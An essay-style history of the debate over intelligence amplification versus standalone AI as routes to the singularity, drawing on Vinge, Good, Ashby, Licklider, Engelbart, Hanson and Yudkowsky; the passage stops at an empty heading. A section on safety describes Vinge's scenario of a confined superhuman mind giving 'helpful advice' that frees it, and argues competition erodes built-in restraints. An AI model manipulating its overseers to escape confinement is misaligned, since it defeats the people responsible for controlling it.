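# Intelligence amplification versus artificial intelligence as routes to the singularity

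## The two routes and the terms used for them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human. In the 1990s the few people who expected such a point disagreed about where those minds would come from. Some expected humans to exceed the natural range of intelligence through better tools, links to computers, drugs or altered genomes. This route is called intelligence amplification, or IA. Others expected engineers to build a machine from scratch, with no human mind as its starting point or as one of its parts. Such a machine is called a standalone AI, because much ordinary AI software serves people as a tool and so belongs to amplification.

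*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the dispute much of its vocabulary. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Many of the others in the dispute read *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life and intellect, and argued on the Extropians mailing list, which was part of the same movement. Those who debated Vinge's ideas there (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) included the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer who meant to build an AI himself, and Vinge, whose answers Hanson passed on. A few roboticists and neuroscientists joined the wider argument, the best known of them Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, as did Eric Drexler, who had proposed machinery that builds things atom by atom.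 Yudkowsky joked, in mock-biblical verse, that each man understood the Singularity through his own profession and trusted that profession above the others.

### What the Singularity is

The word "singularity" predates this debate. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical change approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and used the word more narrowly for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into being and older models of the future stop working. For example, a forecast of next century's economy assumes that people will keep inventing things at about the speed of human thought. That assumption no longer holds once something else does the inventing.

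Vinge drew his main analogy from evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what if" exercises in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran these exercises even faster would outpace people as people outpaced animals, and it could use that advantage to create more intelligent successors. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

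Hanson tried to get Finney and colleagues to examine Vinge's precise claim, then gave up, complaining that it came to little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans." The complaint is partly fair, since Vinge's definition leaves open how fast the changes come. It also leaves open where the superhuman minds come from, so both sides of the dispute could use it. Later writers often made machines part of the definition. In *The Singularity*, for example, Chalmers (2010) takes the core sense of the word to be a process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. In that sense, a world of vastly amplified people would not count as a singularity unless they went on to build such machines.

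Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that people whose intelligence was amplified along the way would also see further ahead, so the Singularity would recede like a horizon and nobody would reach it. Vinge conceded that amplified people might adapt to the change easily, but he kept the term "Singularity" and compared the change to a four-celled embryo becoming a child. One can call the child an enhanced embryo, but that leaves out most of what has happened, including whether the same individual still exists.

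Vinge distinguished two meanings of "more intelligent than human." Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Strong superhumanity is a mind that is qualitatively better. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed. A thousand years of its thinking would probably not add up to one human insight, though the result might be different if someone rewired the mind first. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

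### Four means and two sides

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce such a mind:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. He imagined researchers who were only adjusting a few settings on a lifeless program when the new version surprised them.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. He saw a foretaste in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose pooled expertise he credited with keeping the computer systems of the day from collapsing under their own complexity.
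- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. An implant that returned the answer to a calculation as readily as memory returns a name would be a step in that direction.
- Biology might improve the natural human intellect, say through a drug or a genetic change that lifted reasoning above the human range.

A computer that wakes up by itself is a standalone AI. The other three means keep human minds in the system and make up the human side of the dispute. Vinge used "Intelligence Amplification" more narrowly. He introduced the term for networks and interfaces, to contrast them with the AI projects that people usually imagined, and said little about biology. His dates of 2005 and 2030 rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which every means except biology depends. He reported that most participants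 in a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, while a minority thought that the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Networks are hard to classify. In 1993 Vinge put the users of the network in parentheses, and in his 1998 message to Finney and colleagues he listed minds "growing out of the Internet" as a separate mechanism from amplification. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) again separated an internet that comes to life from amplification as the endpoint of interface research. A network is best classified by where its intelligence would lie. It is amplification if the intelligence would lie in millions of people who think better together than alone, but a network that kept thinking after every user had logged off would be a standalone AI with an unusual origin.

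### Where uploading belongs

Uploading means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer by reproducing how their brain works. Researchers call the technical task whole brain emulation. Vinge did not list it separately, and Hanson thought he had disowned it. Vinge replied to Finney and colleagues that he did not think he had written it off. He even saw a special virtue in uploading, because it avoids most of the arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. A sceptic who doubts that engineers can design a mind may still accept that they could copy one that works. But Vinge thought that uploading in its most conservative form would be only weakly superhuman, because the upload would be the same mind running faster. Outsiders would see something superhuman, but the uploaded people "would not become much greater within themselves".

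An upload would run on a computer, which seems to make it a form of machine intelligence, and Chalmers classes it as one. He defines AI as artificial intelligence of at least human level, and one of his arguments that such AI is coming relies on emulation: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be an AI. The machine's origin hardly matters for his purpose, which is to establish that human-level machines are possible.

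People usually group uploading with intelligence amplification because nobody has to design an upload's intellect, and because the upload begins with a particular person's memories, habits and attachments, even if these later change. Those two facts matter much more than the material the mind runs on when judging how soon the route might succeed and how far to trust the outcome.

### Good's intelligence explosion

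The argument that made superhuman intelligence seem so consequential predates Vinge's paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. If engineers built a machine that was superb at designing computers, its first design would start the process, because the computer it designed ought to be an even better designer.

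Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought that human survival depended on building it early, and that it would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Half in jest, he valued the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that its value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

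B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make brains the usual way. In reply, Good guessed it was "fairly probable" that a machine able to match a man could become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

Good's machine is a standalone AI, although it resembles a brain. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from an instructor's rewards and punishments, much as a child does, but it would not be a copy of any particular person. He saw amplification as a stage on the way to this machine. Until it existed, he wrote, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and computers working in very close partnership, with the computer contributing speed and accuracy and the person contributing imagination. He expected that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980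 would attract large grants for the next step.

Chalmers restates the argument in three steps. First, AI will at least equal an average human. Second, AI will soon afterwards surpass the most intelligent human. Third, that AI will soon lead to AI as far beyond the best human mind as the best human mind is beyond a mouse's. Good's reasoning supports the third step. That reasoning requires each gain in intelligence to make the next gain possible, so someone who thinks improvements become steadily harder to find can accept the first two steps without accepting the third.

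Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, with which people often confuse it. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips and need two years of their own subjective time to double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to only four years. In principle, the speed would pass every finite limit by then, though physical limits would prevent this. The process could produce minds that were very fast but not qualitatively better, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. Yudkowsky had published a version of this calculation. Hanson objected that adding minds does not simply shorten the interval, since the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the time computers took to double in speed. Yudkowsky answered that he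 had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, since nothing guarantees that the doublings continue.

The feedback loop does not require a machine to do the designing. Although Yudkowsky did not favor slow routes, he accepted that uploaded humans or people with improved brains would also make progress faster than ordinary humans. Damien Sullivan pointed out on the list that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He understood why that loop should produce exponential growth but saw no reason for the growth to become explosive.

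Seed AI applies the same loop to a machine that starts out less intelligent than people. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, offered the Extropians a half-finished guide to what he called "The Art of Seed AIs", and Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, based a strategy on the idea. LessWrong's *Seed AI* gives the usual definition: an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help, from minimal intelligence up to the human level or past it. For example, a program that is mediocre at nearly everything but can edit itself might find a slightly faster way to search for improvements, then use the time saved to look for the next one. The designers of a seed AI would only need to build a program good enough to start this process, whereas Good's designers had to build something better than themselves before the explosion could begin.

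Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's proposed machinery for building things atom by atom, appears throughout the arguments of the time. Such a device might place carbon atoms one at a time to form a computer too small to see. Many in the debate expected the technology within decades. It could provide enormously fast computers for AI and, for uploading, instruments fine enough to record a brain. Few of those who relied on nanotechnology could judge it for themselves. Yudkowsky admitted to "the good amateur's grasp we all have" and took Drexler's word for the rest.

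### Where the positions part

People who agreed on these terms could still disagree about which route would reach greater-than-human intelligence first. Vinge thought amplification was the easier route because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Supporters of standalone AI doubted that the human brain, which evolved for other purposes, was a good foundation. How soon a route succeeds is also separate from how abruptly the world changes afterwards. In his message to Finney and colleagues, Vinge saw a high possibility of sudden change with AI, and thought amplification might develop slowly at first and then explosively.

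They also disagreed about safety. A mind that began as a person might keep human sympathies, but it might equally keep human rivalries and have far more power to act on them. A standalone AI would inherit neither, so its safety would depend on what its designers put in their place and on whether a machine more intelligent than its keepers could remain docile, as Good required.

Another question is whether anyone can choose which route arrives first. If competition between companies and states decides the order, nobody can act on a proof that one route is safer. Vinge expected laws against machines more intelligent than people to fail, because each advance in automation is worth too much to whoever gets it first, but he also thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions. Chalmers leaves more room for choice in his version of Good's argument. His "defeaters", which could keep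 the argument's conclusion from coming true, include disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and active prevention.

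## Computers as tools for human thinking: Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of amplifying intelligence is older than the dispute about the Singularity. Between 1956 and 1962, W. Ross Ashby, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart each described how machines could help people with problems too hard for them alone. Engelbart then spent years building the tools he had described and using them to build better ones. His laboratory is a rare historical test of whether people with better tools can start the kind of feedback loop that I. J. Good expected from machines.

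### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought society faced problems beyond any human mind. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) pointed out that few people had tested above an IQ of 150 and none above 200, so searching for a cleverer leader would not help much. He compared this search to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves when the Romans needed a steam engine. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, though his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. With an amplifier of the same ratio, Ashby wrote, a person could bring an IQ of a million to a problem. The figure is rhetorical, since an IQ score compares people with one another and does not measure a quantity that a machine could multiply.

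Ashby took intelligence to be the power of selection, the ability to pick the right option from many. Producing options is easy. He calculated that if someone read the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air as a code, a particular thirteen-symbol equation would appear over a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles symbols may also write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. After learning some mathematics, the child writes fewer equations because he has become selective. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby adds that many intelligence tests score the same ability. For example, a child who names an object correctly has selected one word from all possible words.

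Critics argued that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can never outdo the designer. Ashby replied that selection can be amplified in two stages, as power can. A stoker does little work when he shovels coal into a furnace, but the burning coal turns every wheel in the factory. Similarly, a man who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green has made one bit of selection, because he chose between two options. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits of selection, because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. Ashby admitted in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the designer of such a system is drawing on some other plentiful source of selection, just as the stoker draws on coal. But the person who uses the system can do things that were impossible before.

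Ashby hoped to apply the method to society. People would name the conditions they wanted, for example fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy would disturb it at random until all the conditions held, then stop. He had already built a small device that worked this way, the homeostat. It tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest at the center.

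The obvious difficulty was time. A problem with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100 to the power 1,000 combinations, too many for any machine to try. If each part can be settled separately, there are only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 settings to test, which takes little more than a day at one a second. Ashby had reason to think that the parts of social and economic problems can often be settled separately, but he conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately.

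Ashby's amplifier is hard to classify as intelligence amplification in the sense used in the later dispute. People set the goal, but the machine does the searching and choosing and nobody's own mind improves, so it is closer to a standalone AI that follows human instructions. The machine would also accept any arrangement of society that met the stated conditions, including one its owners would hate for reasons they had not thought to list.

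### Licklider's symbiosis

Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted to keep people involved throughout the work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food.

Licklider drew his evidence from his own working hours, which he tried to log in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable. Once they were, he saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds.

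This was one man's rough log, and Licklider said he hoped it was not typical. If the figure is right, it limits how much time a machine could save. A computer that did all the preparation instantly would leave the other 15 percent of the work, so the same person could do six to seven times as much thinking in a day, but the thinking would be no better. Licklider expected more than this. He had chosen his problems "to an embarrassingly great extent" by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a person free of that work might attempt different problems.

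Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, run simulations and plot whatever the person asked to see. Computers in 1960 could rarely take part in thinking as it happened. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets a twenty-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. A large computer was also too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many users would have to share it. He thought that in ten or fifteen years there might be "thinking centers" with the functions of libraries, connected to one another and to their users by wire.

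Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He was willing to concede to enthusiasts for artificial intelligence that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working for the Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative in human history. Like Good five years later, he expected amplification to come before AI and did not treat the two as rivals.

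### Engelbart's augmented human

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, considered the computer alongside everything else a person thinks with. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that anyone who functions well in a modern culture is already heavily augmented by language, artifacts such as pencils and telephones, methods for solving problems, and training in all of these. He called the person and these aids together the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained.

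Engelbart argued that changing one part of the system can change what the other parts are good for. For example, he imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. It would save some typing, but it would also let a writer put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, and so manage a more complicated argument. He thought systematic work of this kind could produce gains as large as those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

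Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier". He at first rejected it because he wanted to match existing human intelligence to the problems it faced, not make people more intelligent. He later accepted the term in a limited sense. The system as a whole would show more intelligence than an unaided person, but the person's native intelligence would stay the same.

To see how much tools matter, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to make the letters larger if they hurried, and found that their hands and arms grew tired. Engelbart then asked how a civilization would have developed with no better way to write. He thought that keeping records would have been a struggle, that long calculations would have put people off, and that different concepts would probably have evolved. The test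 showed only that writing became harder. Engelbart's conclusion about concepts came from imagining such a civilization, and he described the support it gave his theory as intuitive.

The research plan relied on what people later called bootstrapping. Engelbart recommended that a group of four to six people build tools to improve their own programming, then use those tools to build the next ones. He chose programming partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because the researchers would have to do so much of it themselves that each success would make them better at their own job. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement, and advised the group to adopt more scientific methods if it saw no gains after a year or so.

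In 1968 Engelbart showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. According to an account in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects an online exchange from 2008, they saw the first computer mouse shown in public, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The demonstration established that the tools Engelbart had been describing could work, but not that they had made his team much better at building tools, as bootstrapping required.

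### Whether bootstrapping compounds

Hanson took up this problem in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the world. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool seeking venture capital. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and reveal itself only when it can undercut the firms in most industries. Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closer to carrying out such a plan than anyone else he knew. Engelbart had recognized early that computers could help people make better computer tools, had foreseen in detail what those tools would look like, and had led a skilled team for many years.

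Yet Engelbart's group overtook hardly anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart could have seen modern software, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to escape the same limit.

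Yudkowsky's explanation was that too little of each improvement went into the next one. He used k for the number of further units of improvement that each unit makes possible. Suppose a program that speeds up other programs makes itself 20 percent faster, then spends the time it saves looking for more speedups. The second round brings the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent, but the total never passes 25 percent, because 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … adds up to 0.25. The gains have a ceiling like this whenever k stays below one, but not if it stays at one or above.

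He suggested that a computer gave Engelbart's team perhaps a 10 percent advantage on some problems and left people to do most of the work of improving computers. He observed that a mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own". If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, there might have been "a situation on our hands". A better tool doesn't change the brain that designs the next tool, whereas a seed AI would rewrite the part of itself that does the designing.

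Hanson doubted that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also saw no reason to call a process "recursive" only when it alters the mind's own design, since every new thing people learn to change allows further growth. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the improvement that people could reinvest in better tools, and that he had meant 10 percent as a generous figure. He pointed out that some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor that people can use without a mouse, and he was not convinced that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

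Hanson and Yudkowsky had no measurement of k to settle the matter, and one of Yudkowsky's examples complicates his explanation. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, an AI program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for rewriting rules. This was a tighter loop than Engelbart's, but it still ran out of improvements, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked the insight to search well. A tight loop is therefore not enough, and a self-improving AI would also need to be good at finding improvements.

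Engelbart's group is an imperfect test of UberTool because it never meant to keep its gains to itself. Engelbart's 1962 plan included a separate team to turn the laboratory's methods into practical systems for other people. If the tools did compound, much of the benefit would have gone to the wider computer industry, and Yudkowsky listed the difficulty of keeping knowledge private among the reasons Engelbart did not pull ahead. The group also lost its funding, so it is impossible to know what another ten years would have brought. Still, this small group of augmented people gained no lasting lead despite starting early and having an unusually good idea of what to build, which counts against expecting the human route to produce a sudden takeover by one team.

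### What the writers of the 1990s took from this work

There is little evidence that the writers of the 1990s built directly on these three men. Yudkowsky said in the 2008 exchange that he had "started to read" Engelbart's report. By then he had been writing about self-improving AI for ten years, so he probably did not get the idea of a feedback loop from Engelbart. Some cybernetics enthusiasts were certainly reading Ashby, since the Principia Cybernetica Web, a project of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, put *An Introduction to Cybernetics* online in 1999.

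Vinge's "Intelligence Amplification" is almost Ashby's phrase, and the research projects that Vinge proposed in 1993 join people to computers much as Licklider had done. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because a phrase can spread without the theory behind it and people using computers to think were a common sight by 1993. Vinge also hoped that the users themselves would be superhuman, an aim that Engelbart had disclaimed because he wanted ordinary people to work within a better system.

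## Vinge's 1993 case for amplifying human intelligence

In his 1993 paper for the NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge wanted people to take research on networks and interfaces as seriously as AI, although most people who thought about superhuman minds at the time imagined an AI project. He wrote that intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He didn't want anyone to neglect AI or cut its funding, because he expected each kind of research to help the other.

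### The argument from a working brain

Vinge's argument starts from the fact that evolution has already produced a mind that can see, speak, plan and learn, so in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". In his view, the builders of an AI have to solve them again, first by figuring out what people really are and then by building a machine that is all of that. Someone who amplifies a person can skip both stages and supply only what the person lacks. For example, a chemist can use a program that simulates molecules without knowing how her own brain recognizes a promising result.

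Vinge's expectations about hardware also favored amplification. He thought writing the software for a mind would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably have to wait for computers substantially more powerful than the brain. An amplified person could use much less powerful computers, because the brain would still do most of the thinking.

Vinge said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test, and he took this as evidence that amplification already worked. He did not report testing such a pair. Even if he was right, such tests are meant for unaided people, so a perfect score would show only that the pair had reached the top of the human range.

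Vinge also offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together and benefit each other, is a great driving force in evolution. Both ideas suggest that something new can grow out of an older form of life by joining it. But neither suggests that this is easier than starting afresh, because evolution never starts afresh, so there is nothing to compare. Cairns-Smith's example may even be discouraging for humans, because if he was right, the newer form of life eventually stopped needing the crystals.

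### Research that nobody called amplification

Vinge thought amplification was already under way and that most of its developers did not recognize it. He considered every improvement in people's ability to find or share information to be, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, an engineer who wrote a better email program in 1993 was making its users slightly more intelligent, though she would have called it office software. Such work did not depend on anyone believing in the Singularity, because companies would pay for it anyway. In 1998 Vinge told Finney and colleagues that amplification could "sneak up on us" out of research that seemed unrelated.

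Such a broad definition also includes writing and the telephone. Damien Sullivan made a similar point to Finney and colleagues, arguing that language, money, writing and law already join people into firms that can build things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. In that sense, he wrote, the Singularity had already happened or was happening now. If Sullivan was right, better office software continues a very old process, and its steady progress does not show that a superhuman mind is close.

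Vinge proposed projects that would push this ordinary research further. A computer science department of the time could have started any of these:

- People and computers would work together on problems that researchers usually gave to machines alone. One example was hill climbing, the search for the best solution by repeated small improvements. The computer would display the possibilities and the person would steer by intuition.
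- Artists and graphics programs would combine their abilities, so that the computer did more than save labor.
- Teams of humans and computers would enter chess tournaments. Vinge thought this could encourage research on amplification, as admitting computers to tournaments had encouraged research on chess programs.
- Portable interfaces would give people access to computers and networks away from a desk.
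- Systems that advised people on decisions would also take guidance from them.
- Software for office networks would treat a group of colleagues as a single organism and keep each member's expertise separate from their ego. Vinge warned that in politics it would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.
- People would use the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought progress was fastest here and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

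Some of his other suggestions joined electronics to living tissue. They ranged from artificial limbs and slow brain links for stroke patients to animal embryos whose brains would develop around a fast connection to a computer. A reprint of the essay, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, includes comments he added in 2003. By then the chess champion Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, but as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still did not admit human-computer teams.

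### Whether a working brain helps if nobody can edit it

A working brain is less useful to an engineer who cannot read or change it. This problem came up in September 1998, in a debate organized by Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998) writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, that 13 did, and that anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians list. Much of that discussion was about how quickly the world would change, but a short exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and another member, Joe Jenkins, addressed the center of Vinge's argument.

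Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, claimed that designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. He therefore expected the first people with improved brains to simply build AIs. Jenkins asked why anyone had to untangle the whole brain rather than just its interfaces. Yudkowsky answered that people would want to make basic improvements, "not just surface links to pocket calculators".

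Yudkowsky accepted part of Vinge's argument. He said that the designer of a mind must first work out how the brain does its job and then write a program that does the same, which are Vinge's two stages. The two men disagreed about how to use that understanding. A programmer can organize new code so that one part is easy to change without disturbing the others, but a surgeon has to work with the brain as it evolved.

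Vinge's paper contains a partial answer to Yudkowsky, which is that engineers may not need to untangle the brain to add to it. He suggested building systems that relied on living tissue for the features that engineers did not yet understand well enough to reproduce, so they could use the brain as a working component. Vinge also thought that a slow link might not need to reach exactly the right neurons, because people learn well enough to adapt to whatever connection they had.

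But this does not help someone who wants to change how the brain reasons. Vinge conceded that even adding a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder than adding a slow one, which is why he turned to embryos. His proposal was for animals. If people did the same with humans, each subject might need twenty years to grow up and begin research, more than half the time between Vinge's paper and 2030, the later of his two dates for the Singularity. A working brain is therefore a much larger advantage for building a better team of person and machine than for building a better kind of mind, which Vinge thought was more important.

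His argument also assumes that nobody can build an AI without first understanding people. I. J. Good had already imagined training an artificial neural network with rewards and punishments, which might produce a mind its makers did not understand. Vinge himself described another such case, in which a computer wakes up while researchers are adjusting a few settings. If such a method worked, AI would require neither of his two stages, and the brain's head start would matter much less.

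Yudkowsky also objected that enhancement would be slow. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it a "Slow Horizon" because its feedback loop has two steps, in which technology has to improve people and they then have to improve the technology. An AI that redesigns itself needs only one step. He had written guides to enhancing intelligence by brain surgery, but thought the methods would take years and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective. At most, he expected a few enhanced specialists to help write the final lines of an AI's code. In another message in the thread, he conceded that if the Singularity came through changes to the brain, his description of a seed AI and his conclusions from it would be irrelevant.

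By then Vinge also seemed less confident in amplification, which he had called the "much easier road" only five years earlier. Although he called betting on the outcome foolish, he ranked the possibilities for Finney and colleagues. His first choice was a very sudden change arising from huge numbers of small networked devices. His second was no Singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines form a single larger organism. The list broke off at number five, and the first four did not include a conventional AI project. This ranking was compatible with his earlier view, since he could think amplification was easier than AI and still expect something else to happen before either.

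Vinge's fiction shows how long he had been interested in the human route. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. Yudkowsky described *True Names* (1981) as a story about enhancement through links between brains and computers, though Vinge's paper also cites it for an artificial mind that runs slowly. In *Marooned in Realtime*, people emerge from suspended animation to find the Earth empty. Hal Finney, who first met Vinge's idea of the Singularity in this novel, thought that the missing people had been merging into a group mind through technology that resembled telepathy. Yudkowsky found the purest machine minds only in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and suggested that slow enhancement simply makes better stories.

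### Why Vinge could not call amplification safer

Vinge had hoped that his survey of amplification would turn up some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity, since people would take part in what came next. In the end he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. Some of them looked frightening to him.

An informal reviewer of Vinge's original paper had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge (1993) made the point himself in *Technological Singularity*, the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He worried that amplified people might keep the instinct, formed over millions of years of evolution, to see competition as deadly. He thought much of this instinct was unnecessary in a modern economy, where the losers copy the winners' tricks and end up working in their enterprises. A mind built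 from scratch, by contrast, might be much more benign. Vinge also did not think that amplifying everyone together would remove the danger. His original paper warned that even if the internet woke up along with all of humanity, people could see the result as a nightmare.

Vinge was no more reassuring about AI. Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their output. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have ten years to think in about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The masters could refuse any advice they did not fully understand, but then he would be much less useful to them.

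Vinge raised a similar difficulty about building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would lead people to favor the more dangerous machine.

None of this makes amplification safer. An amplified person who thought a million times faster would be as hard to confine as an AI, and companies or armies would have the same reason to remove any restraints. If nobody can control a superhuman mind of either kind, safety depends on what the mind wants. Vinge gave AI a slight advantage here, but his argument about competition weakens it. A machine without animal instincts is not necessarily kind, and its builders may make it aggressive if competition rewards dangerous machines.

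### From an easier route to a slower one

Vinge later became more interested in amplification as a possible way to slow the transition or help people keep up with it. In his talk for Accelerating Change in September 2005, he contrasted a "soft takeoff" lasting years with a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Amplification appealed to him because it might let researchers keep up as events accelerated. He admitted that it might not slow the transition, but thought it could give people room for some thought and control.

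Vinge still took the danger from human nature seriously. His friend Mike Gannis had argued that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, and joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge accepted the argument and proposed two remedies. Governments should encourage public research on amplification, since they could not ban secret military research on it. As many people as possible should also benefit from amplification, because he thought humanity as a whole was wiser than any individual.

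In 2008 Vinge published a list of five routes to the Singularity, which Gizmodo summarized, and direct improvement of the brain was still one of them. Vinge (2010) left it out of *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, which listed AI, amplification, networks of people and computers, and "Digital Gaia", a world filled with tiny networked devices. He wrote that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs".

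Vinge observed that many enthusiasts saw amplification as "a safe and comforting path", because people who grew more intelligent along the way might find the Singularity no harder to follow than earlier technological revolutions. He disagreed that extreme amplification would be safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he thought it could also come gradually. He hoped that amplification and human networks would let something like humanity guide further progress, but noted that those networks would never include more than a few billion people, while machines had much more room to grow.

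Vinge's 2010 notes did not repeat his claim that amplification was the easier route. He told the AI researchers in his audience that they would probably achieve everything AI optimists had ever hoped for, and he asked what would happen if most of the routes succeeded. He compared the result to the Cambrian Explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He reasoned that ordinary people might still have a place among so many kinds of mind, because disasters can happen to anyone and humans are "the all-purpose backup".

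## Networks and human–machine teams as superhuman minds

Some people in the 1990s expected the first superhuman mind to be a combination of people and computers. They thought neither had to be superhuman alone, provided each supplied what the other lacked. The combinations they imagined ranged from a few people at their computers to everyone on the internet.

### Clemmensen's collaboration

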